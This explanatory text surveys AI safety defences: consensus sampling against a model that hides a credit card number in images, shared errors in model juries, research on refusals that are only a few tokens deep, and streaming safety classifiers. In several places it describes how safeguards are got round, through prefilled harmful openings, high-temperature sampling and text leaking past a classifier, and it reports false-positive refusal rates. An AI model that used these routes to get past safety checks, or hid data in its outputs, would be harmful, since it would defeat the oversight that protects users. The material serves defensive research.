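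The method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The system must be able to sample from every model and to calculate the probability of any response under every model. It then repeats the following steps for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response y.
2. Calculate the probability of y under all k models and sort these from smallest to largest.
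3. Return y with a probability equal to the acceptance ratio:

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the system has not returned a response after R rounds, it abstains. With three models, of which two are safe, the ratio works out as follows:

| Probabilities of y under the three models | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
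|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.010, 0.008, 0.0001 | 0.00405 | 0.00603 | 0.67 |
| 0.3, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.10007 | 0.001 |

In the second row, two models could easily have written the response, so the system usually accepts it. In the third row, only one model is likely to have written the response, so the system rejects it 999 times out of 1,000, whether it is brilliant or malicious. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but the chance of acceptance depends only on their ratios.

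The risk of a model is its probability of writing an unsafe response to the prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. A single round writes y with a probability equal to the average of all k probabilities, and then accepts it with the ratio above. Multiplying the two cancels the average of all k, so a round returns y with probability

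g(y) = average of the s smallest probabilities of y

The average of the s smallest probabilities is no higher than the average of any other s of them, including those from the s safest models. Summing g(y) over all unsafe responses therefore gives at most the average risk of the s safest models. This bounds the risk for one round, and R rounds multiply the bound by at most R.

If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million, five rounds give a risk of at most five in a million, whatever the third model does. Picking one of the three at random would give a risk of up to one in three. The bound also holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the developer does not need to specify one. But the bound is useful only when the two safer models have a low enough risk. If each had a risk of 20%, the bound for five rounds would be 100%.

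The chance that a round returns anything at all is Z, the sum of g(y) over all responses. The system abstains only if every round fails, which has probability

(1 − Z)^R

With Z = 0.3 and R = 5, the system abstains 17% of the time. Ten rounds would reduce this to 3% but double the bound on the risk. The risk itself grows more slowly than the bound. The system returns y with probability g(y) × [1 − (1 − Z)^R] / Z, so with these values five rounds multiply the single-round risk by 2.8, and no number of rounds can multiply it by more than 1/Z, or 3.3. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can lower either the abstention rate or the worst-case risk without raising the other.

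One test of consensus sampling used the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each image. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Z is about one half in this setup, so the formula gives abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%. The observed rates are consistent with these, given the small sample. The test was easy because the two safe sources were identical and the third gave a probability of zero to every image but its own.

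### Little overlap on long text

Different language models rarely have such similar probabilities. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of the probabilities the two models give each response. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same thing. If two models are safe and a third gives no probability to their responses, Z is half the overlap of the two safe models.

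Small differences in style can shrink the overlap quickly. Suppose two safe models differ only in a series of independent choices, such as whether to use a comma or a dash. One model picks the first option 60% of the time, and the other 40%.

| Number of choices | Overlap | Z | Abstains, R = 5 | Abstains, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 2.2% | 90% | 64% |
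| 200 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99% | 96% |

A model that has used dashes in the first paragraph will probably keep using them, so Kalai and colleagues expect the overlap between models to shrink more slowly than it would if each choice were independent. They still call low overlap a crucial limitation, and point to an experiment in which even models trained in the same way overlapped little.

Consensus sampling extends the method of *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which trains models on separate parts of the data and samples only where they agree. The paper also combined two models at each token instead of comparing whole responses, and the result predicted text slightly better than either model alone. Combining token by token avoids abstention, but the risk factors multiply across tokens. If the models agree on 95% of the probability at each token, a 200-token response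 can be up to about 28,500 times as likely as under the safe model ((1/0.95)^200).

Overlap is much higher for short, tightly specified outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the style of one small, trusted model, for example by letting the large models supply only short hints. Another option is to multiply the acceptance ratio by a constant and cap the result at 1. Multiplying by eight makes abstention much rarer but raises the bound on the risk eightfold.

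The method is also hard to use outside an AI company because it requires the exact probability of a response that another model generated, and commercial APIs reveal few probabilities.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version of consensus sampling that never abstains. It starts with the same R rounds but keeps the rejected responses. If every round fails, it takes the s responses with the highest acceptance ratios, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the models assign, leaving out the s smallest, and returns the response with the highest total. The method is meant to stop malicious models from blocking good responses by giving them very low probabilities.

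The paper tested both methods with simulated probabilities based on small Qwen models. Its "safe rate" is the share of prompts that end with a response from a safe model, so an abstention counts against it. Subtracting the safe and abstention rates from 100% gives the share of responses from unsafe models:

| Situation | Method | From a safe model | Abstains | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
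| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new version is more useful. When most of the models are safe, 83% of the responses users receive come from a safe model, compared with 72% for the original. But users also receive more than twice as many responses from unsafe models. If such a response could contain a hidden security hole, abstaining would usually be better.

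The paper's bound on the risk is

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that the final selection returns something unsafe. The proof treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling, which was 72% in the paper's own tests, so the second term was far from negligible there.

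The selection rule can also favour the responses that consensus sampling was designed to reject. Suppose R is 2 and the system has rejected the responses in the second and third rows of the earlier table. With three models and s = 2, the rule compares responses only by the largest probability any model gives them, so the system returns the response with 0.3, which only one model was likely to write, instead of the one with 0.010.

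### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Agreement among the models does not protect against a flaw they all share. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while the same jailbreak often works on many.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often models from different developers make the same mistake. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. No cutoff based on agreement can remove these errors. Liu estimates their frequency as

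P(all M models are wrong) × c^M

where c is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. Suppose that four models are each wrong 20% of the time and that c is one half. If their errors are independent, they all give the same wrong answer once in 10,000 questions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the formula gives 44 in 10,000.

Samples from a single model are even less independent. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) had Qwen3-8B answer each multiple-choice medical question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight first answers agreed for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A conformal cutoff on agreement must accept or reject all unanimous answers together, because their scores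 are identical.

The team's own system, ProbeGuard, checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It then searches for documents that contradict the answer and has the model answer eight more times with these documents in the prompt. Across three sets of medical questions, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and for 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The documents mattered more than the challenge itself, since telling the model to argue the other side without documents changed none of the 746 majorities on MedQA.

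ProbeGuard combines the two signals into a score and sets a cutoff with Learn then Test. The bound here limits the error rate among the questions the system answers, which is closer to what a doctor would want to know. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The limit was not demanding, because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. With more calibration questions from MedQA, the system could also meet a limit of 10%, but then it answered only 22% of the unanimous questions. The extra check took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for producing the answers.

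When the team combined the calibration questions from MedQA with medical questions from MMLU-Pro, no cutoff met any of the limits they tried, because the error rates of the two sets were too different even though both contain medical exam questions. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate such a system on its own cases and recalibrate it whenever the mix changes.

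## Models that refuse partway through a response, since 2024

Chat models that refuse a dangerous request usually do so in their first few words. Since 2024, researchers have looked for ways to make models refuse later, after they have started writing a harmful response. Some methods also hide the text written so far or replace only the harmful passage.

### A refusal is sampled text

A model's own refusal is sampled text, so the prompt determines only how likely a refusal is. The same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

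*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond inconsistently to the same plainly worded harmful request. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were each given 876 requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 responses. At a temperature of 1, the five responses got differing labels for 13% to 24% of requests. At a temperature of 0, the labels still differed for 5% to 12%, partly because of small rounding differences on the GPU and partly because the labelling model was inconsistent.

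The variation was greatest where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. This applied to 89% of requests for copyrighted text and to none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent but did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1 (3.0%), possibly because some of the text was less coherent.

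In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled at temperatures up to 2, with truncation to keep the text readable. They drew ten responses to each of a set of requests that seven open models refuse under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still refusals, but 15% to 38% of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that did not refuse. If every response had the same 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, 57% of the requests would get at least one non-refusal in ten draws. The non-refusals therefore probably cluster on borderline requests, although some may have been gibberish and so not counted in the 15% to 38%.

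Their remedy uses greedy decoding to determine whether the model refuses. The software starts a greedy response and compares it, token by token, with a list of typical refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new response at the high temperature. If it keeps matching, the user gets the greedy refusal. This preserved 98.3% of refusals and added 2% to 4% to the waiting time for other requests. The method works because refusals are so uniform. On one set of harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5 7B's 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The method also preserves mistaken refusals, and it adds no protection when the greedy response is harmful.

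Whether a model refuses is largely determined before it generates the first word. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt ranked refused prompts above answered ones more than 99% of the time.

### Safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much depends on these standard openings. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team then gave such openings to base models, which have no safety training, and let them write the rest. The table shows the share of responses that were harmful:

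| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model learns from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then do what they were asked. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe just by making such openings likely.

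To test whether training takes this shortcut, the team compared base and safety-trained models at every position of 330 harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. At each position, the team gave both models the same instruction and the harmful answer up to that point, then measured the KL divergence between their next-token predictions.

If the first token could only be "I" or "Sure", and the trained model gave "I" a probability of 0.95 while the base model gave it 0.05, the divergence between the models would be 2.65 nats. If only two tokens were possible 50 tokens into the harmful answer, and the models gave one of them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52, the divergence would be less than 0.001 nats. For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

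The product rule explains why such shallow training can still look effective:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, even when the second factor is close to 1. The team tested the second factor by starting Llama 2 7B Chat's responses with tokens from the harmful answers. The model gave a harmful completion 42% of the time after five such tokens and 57% after 40, but almost never when it wrote the whole response itself.

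### Why the effect stays near the beginning

Qi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty in refusing partway through a response to the training data. People who write example responses do not write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

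Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why training a model to refuse affects the first word of a refusal more than later, predictable words. Training changes a model most where it predicts badly. If the correct next token has probability p, the training signal for that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. A base model may give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, for a signal of 0.98. After "I cannot fulfill your", it may give "request" a probability of 0.97, for a signal of 0.03. They proved that when the next token's probability exceeds 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's parameters is smaller than C × √(2ε), where C limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters.

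In their measurements of real refusals, however, the later probabilities were closer to 0.5 than to 1, and at 0.5 the signal is still half its maximum. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and the gaps in the training data probably matter too.

Other training can affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes training three open models, which earlier developers had stripped of safety guardrails, on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The researchers presented the pairs in three stages from easy to hard, and after each stage the updated model became the new reference for training. They then measured how much training had lowered the log probabilities of tokens 20 to 100 in unsafe responses. The average reduction was 9.0, which makes a typical token about 8,000 times less likely. Standard training in random order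 gave a reduction of 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely.

Making one particular unsafe text improbable does not ensure that a model will refuse. When a response had already started harmfully, the three models tested still completed it harmfully 15% to 29% of the time, compared with 34% to 60% with standard training.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model still decides early, but it first writes an explicit assessment of the request, followed by a decision field that determines what kind of response to give. The effect of training on the token probabilities spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Safety no longer depends on the wording of a refusal, but it still depends on a decision made before the response.

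### Training on responses that begin badly

Qi and colleagues also tried supplying the missing examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The text jumps abruptly from the first step of dangerous instructions to "I cannot fulfill your request".

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model had to refuse immediately half of the time, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with every length equally likely. It was trained to produce only the refusal, not the harmful tokens before it. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions with answers the model had given before this training, to preserve its behaviour on other requests.

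| Harmful tokens already in the response | Harmful completions before | Harmful completions after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped when the model wrote the opening itself. In a test that varied the temperature and truncation settings, the rate of harmful results on the 330 instructions fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model lost little general usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But none of the harmful openings in the table is longer than those in the training data, so these results do not show whether the model learned to recognise harm at any point in a response.

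### Starting again with a reset token

A late refusal leaves the harmful beginning on the user's screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, therefore taught models to write a special reset token when a response becomes unsafe. The model then starts a new response, and the software deletes everything up to and including the token before returning the text. The deleted part stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer response. Asked for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence, one model wrote "Sure," followed by the reset token, and then asked the user to explain the goal in a non-violent way. Deleting text also lets a model recover when no available next token leads to a safe ending.

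The team started with base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The training data consisted of 12,260 pairs of better and worse replies to ordinary requests and 1,367 pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. Training had two stages:

1. The software cut each unsafe response at random points until the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated the beginning as unsafe. The model learned to follow this beginning with the reset token and the safe response.
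2. The model learned from preferences. An unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe response was better than the full unsafe response. An uninterrupted safe response was better than a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe response, which discouraged needless resets.

The team then tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of unsafe responses:

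| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, without resets | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| First stage, with resets | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Both stages, without resets | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Both stages, with resets | 6.1% | 1.5% |

The first stage had little effect because the models rarely used the token. After the second stage, Gemma reset on 61% of the prompts and Llama on 50%. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and classified the results, so the figures may not include harms that this classifier tends to miss.

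Sampling increased the advantage of resets. At a temperature of 1, Llama's rate of unsafe responses rose to 14.4% without resets and to 2.8% with them. In ten draws, the model without resets produced at least one unsafe response for 66% of the prompts, compared with 16% for the model with resets. Even the safer of two responses from the model without resets was less safe, on average, than a single response from the model with them.

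On these harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible text, and the models produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Many of the resets were probably false alarms, since Llama reset on half the prompts but gave unsafe answers to only 5% of them without the token. An operator can adjust how often the models reset by changing the token's logit. Subtracting 5 from the logit removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level, but subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe responses. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

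The reset token is itself sampled, so truncation can remove it when its probability is low, just as it can remove the opening of a refusal.

### Repairing one passage

Discarding the whole response makes sense if the request was harmful, but not if a long and useful answer contains one offensive sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back to a chosen point instead. The model writes a token that identifies the broken policy, copies the bad passage, and then writes a second token and a replacement. The rest of the response stays in place. In one of the prompts for generating training data, an answer about good leaders contains the sentence "He is smart and confident", and the repair changes "He is" to "They are".

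The test used 100 responses that began helpfully and then broke off in the middle of a toxic passage. The ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a version with resets did so in 45%, and the version that repaired passages did so in 9%. The comparison favoured the repair method because its training examples resembled the test, whereas the reset method was designed for refusing harmful requests.

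In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier training data made ordinary answers much worse. A judge model preferred a standard model's answers 71.8% of the time. The original tests had missed this because they measured general ability only on mathematics problems, where scores barely changed. The team fixed the problem by inserting harmful passages into the model's own good answers, so that the correct continuation was the rest of the original answer. The judge then preferred the standard model's answers only 50.6% of the time.

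In a shorter version of the repair, the model writes one token for the type of violation and another that means "delete the last x tokens", then continues. This uses about 73 fewer tokens per correction than copying and replacing the passage. The software has to hold a small amount of text in a buffer so that it can delete it before the user sees it. If a bad passage is longer than the buffer, the user will already have seen part of it.

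After supervised training, the model practised on its own responses, with a second model as critic. The rewards were:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe throughout, nothing deleted | +1 |
| Bad passage deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Bad passage deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless passage deleted | −0.5 |
| Bad passage left in place | −1 |

With these values, if the model's repairs always succeed, deleting a doubtful passage gives the higher expected reward when the passage is more than 43% likely to be bad. If only half of its repairs succeed, the threshold rises to 52%.

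The team trained five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The ranges show how often they produced harmful content:

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful passage placed mid-response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Deletion, supervised training only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Deletion, with reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

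Supervised training was enough for the planted passages, which resembled its examples. Reinforcement learning was needed for harmful requests, where the models had to deal with their own mistakes. Sel and colleagues suggest that it also taught the models to avoid harmful text in the first place, but their experiment shows that this was the smaller part of the effect. When they blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the standard model. The trained models scored within half a point of the standard models on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

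### Inserting the start of the assistant's turn again

Getting a model to refuse partway through a response does not always require retraining. The input to a chat model contains special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's turn begins. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse directly after these tokens, so *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserts them again in the middle of a response. This puts the model back at the kind of position where it learned to refuse, with the harmful text now part of the prefix.

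In the first version of the method, the software copies the unfinished response at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It inserts the special tokens into the copy and lets the model continue it for up to 20 tokens. If this continuation contains a refusal, the software stops the response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original.

The second version uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens. This activity is a long list of numbers h, and the probe calculates

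P(harmful) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w·h + b))]

where w·h multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is a learned constant. To train the probe, the team took 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations and recorded the activity every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens. The probes classified more than 99.5% of examples from separate conversations correctly. Probes that read the last token of the response itself did consistently worse, which fits Zeng and colleagues' difficulty in judging individual tokens.

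The activity for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of a response and separated as the response grew longer. This is compatible with Howard and colleagues' near-perfect predictions from the prompt, because their classifier predicts whether the model will refuse, while this one predicts whether the conversation is harmful. A model can fail to refuse a harmful request whose purpose is disguised.

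In the main test, the team placed 500 tokens of a harmful answer in the response and checked whether Gemma 2 9B refused to continue. The first column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests. The other two columns give false positives on seven standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False positives, standard tests | False positives, XSTest |
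|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 0–1.3% | 0–1.5% | 14.0% |
| Late-refusal training | 47.0–61.3% | 0–2.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 0.1–3.4% | 20.6% |
| Inserted tokens with lookahead | 79.2–93.6% | 0–0.6% | 6.2% |
| Inserted tokens with probe | 99.7–100% | 0–1.8% | 0.4% |

Late-refusal training, which Qi and colleagues introduced, had lost much of its effect by this point. In their original method, harmful beginnings were at most 100 tokens long. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that such training often makes models reject harmless questions at double-digit rates, but on Gemma it did not raise the rate noticeably. The XSTest figures for the last three methods count only alarms from the added checks. Gemma would presumably still refuse many of the 14% of questions it refuses on its own.

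How well the lookahead works depends on how well the model learned to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the lookahead it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The lookahead worked less well on a small DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, while the probe still caught nearly everything.

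The probe also kept working after further training, such as a developer might do to adapt an open model to a new task. After 50 steps of additional training on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of the Gemma model with late-refusal training fell from 90% to 10% in a test with 100 harmful tokens. With the probe, the rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

Each check with the probe took about 25 milliseconds regardless of response length, while a separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds to check 10,000 tokens. But the probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial APIs generally do not provide. Both versions can let some harmful text through before the next check.

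### What these tests show about ordinary use

Most of these tests begin with harmful text that another model wrote, so they measure how a model behaves once a response has turned harmful, not how often that happens. Suppose a model starts to answer 5% of harmful requests. If it completes 57% of those answers, as Llama 2 did after 40 tokens, 2.9% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. At the 4.5% completion rate after late-refusal training, 0.2% do.

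This calculation assumes that models respond to their own openings as they do to planted ones, which may be too optimistic. A model that has started to answer may have misjudged the request, and that error can persist as it writes. Late refusals also seem to be rare without special training. Howard and colleagues examined refusals produced by greedy decoding that their software had failed to recognise from the opening. Only 4.3% began as if the model would comply. Most of the others opened with a deflection, an objection or an unusual form of refusal.

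Tests without planted text are better evidence for ordinary use. In these tests, resets reduced Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses from 14.4% to 2.8% at a temperature of 1, and deletion with reinforcement learning reduced harmful responses from about a quarter to 1% or 2%. Models can therefore learn to correct harmful text they began themselves. However, both experiments used only harmful prompts, and their models had at most 9 billion parameters.

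Most people send harmless requests, so for them false positives matter more. The seven standard tests contain few of the difficult cases, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's murder scene. Repeated checks also make a false positive more likely. A 2,000-token response checked every 100 tokens gets about 20 checks. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 2% of harmless responses would be cut off. Errors on the same response are probably correlated, which would lower the total.

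If a model stops because of a false alarm, the user is left with half an answer and a refusal. If it instead resets and writes a new response that still answers the question, the user may lose only about a second.

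## Classifiers that stop a response as it is written, since 2025

A model that resets or refuses partway through a response has to detect the problem itself. A separate classifier can instead score each new token and stop the response, even if the main model would have continued. A company can retrain the classifier when new risks appear, or change its threshold, without altering the main model.

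### Learning to judge an unfinished response

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues), published by Anthropic in January 2025, describes such a system in detail. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the response. Both learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, and forbids help obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. To produce training data, a language model without safety training wrote prompts and responses for each category. The team then varied these by translating and paraphrasing them, and added a large collection of ordinary harmless text.

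The response classifier is itself a language model with one extra output, a score between 0 and 1 after every token. Each training response has a single label y, which is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. As in FUDGE, every prefix inherits the label of the complete text. Training minimises

L = λ × L_next + [ℓ(y, p_1) + ℓ(y, p_2) + … + ℓ(y, p_T)]

where p_t is the score after t tokens. The penalty ℓ is −log p_t for a harmful response and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are expensive. On a harmless response, a score of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.9 has a penalty of 2.30. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It discourages the classifier from fitting the training labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

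If ten training responses begin identically and three turn out to be harmful, the classifier's total penalty for that opening is lowest when it gives the opening a score of 0.3. The score therefore estimates how likely the finished response is to be harmful, even when the text so far is harmless.

### Why one high score is enough

The system stops the response as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a harmless response gets these scores:

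| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Highest score so far | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The response ends at the third token, before the fourth and fifth scores would have corrected the mistake. The running maximum in the bottom row is therefore the score that matters in use.

Training on the individual scores would treat the spike at token 3 as a single mistake. Training on the running maximum repeats its penalty at every later token, which raises the total for the last three tokens from 1.62 to 2.90. The drawback is that the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the individual scores s_t and gradually switch over:

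p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training.

The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

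### From 44% of traffic to 0.38 points

The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But a system that refuses nearly half of all traffic ought to be hard to jailbreak, so the result does not establish that a usable version would resist jailbreaks equally well.

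One report's apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which could send users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with ordinary safety training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. The prompt classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding the response classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining harmful answers, which reduced the rate to 0.5%.

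Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection matters for long projects. They assume someone with an unguarded model completes each step of a process 95% of the time. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a guarded model gives full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success drops to 50%. The average chance of completing a step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing ten steps falls from 60% to 7%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a person whose first attempt fails can often ask again.

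The team then built a more practical version with a longer list of harmless categories, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. It refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

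The drop from 44% to 0.38 points overstates the improvement, because the later version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which is still a large reduction. This version also resisted the testers' old prompts better than the prototype had, but nobody had designed those prompts to defeat the new version.

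The practical version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team calculated this from API prices and the average length of 1,000 exchanges, about 19,300 tokens for the prompt and 600 for the response. Because both classifiers were the same size and the response classifier processed only about 3% of the text, most of the added cost came from checking long prompts.

### Stopping too late

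A classifier can stop a harmful response too late, after the user has received the dangerous part. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. If the response classifier had blocked a response, they cut the text at the token where the classifier's score first exceeded the threshold. Another language model then judged whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It judged 117 responses harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

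The system missed another 3.3% of attempts completely, so harmful text may have reached the user in up to 4.5% of cases. The 1.17% also understates how often a stop comes too late, because its denominator includes attempts that the prompt classifier blocked before the model wrote anything.

### A probe that screens every exchange

A classifier cannot judge a reply such as "Yes, twice that amount" without seeing the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the prompt and response together. It scores the prompt first, then checks the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes. This made the system harder to jailbreak but increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half.

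To reduce computation, the team had a classifier that needs little compute screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage, since a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The first classifier must miss few harmful exchanges, though, because the second never checks the ones it lets through.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, similar to the one in Any-Depth Alignment but applied at every token. The probe uses internal activity that the main model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

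A simple probe produces isolated spikes. During training, the team therefore averages its raw scores z, which work like logits, over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4 each, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm. A score of 8 alone would correspond to more than 99.9%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

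The second change concerns the labels. Suppose two training conversations share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. With the ordinary loss, the best score for the opening is 50%, although it contains nothing wrong. The team instead weights the penalty at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / [exp(z̄_16) + … + exp(z̄_T)]

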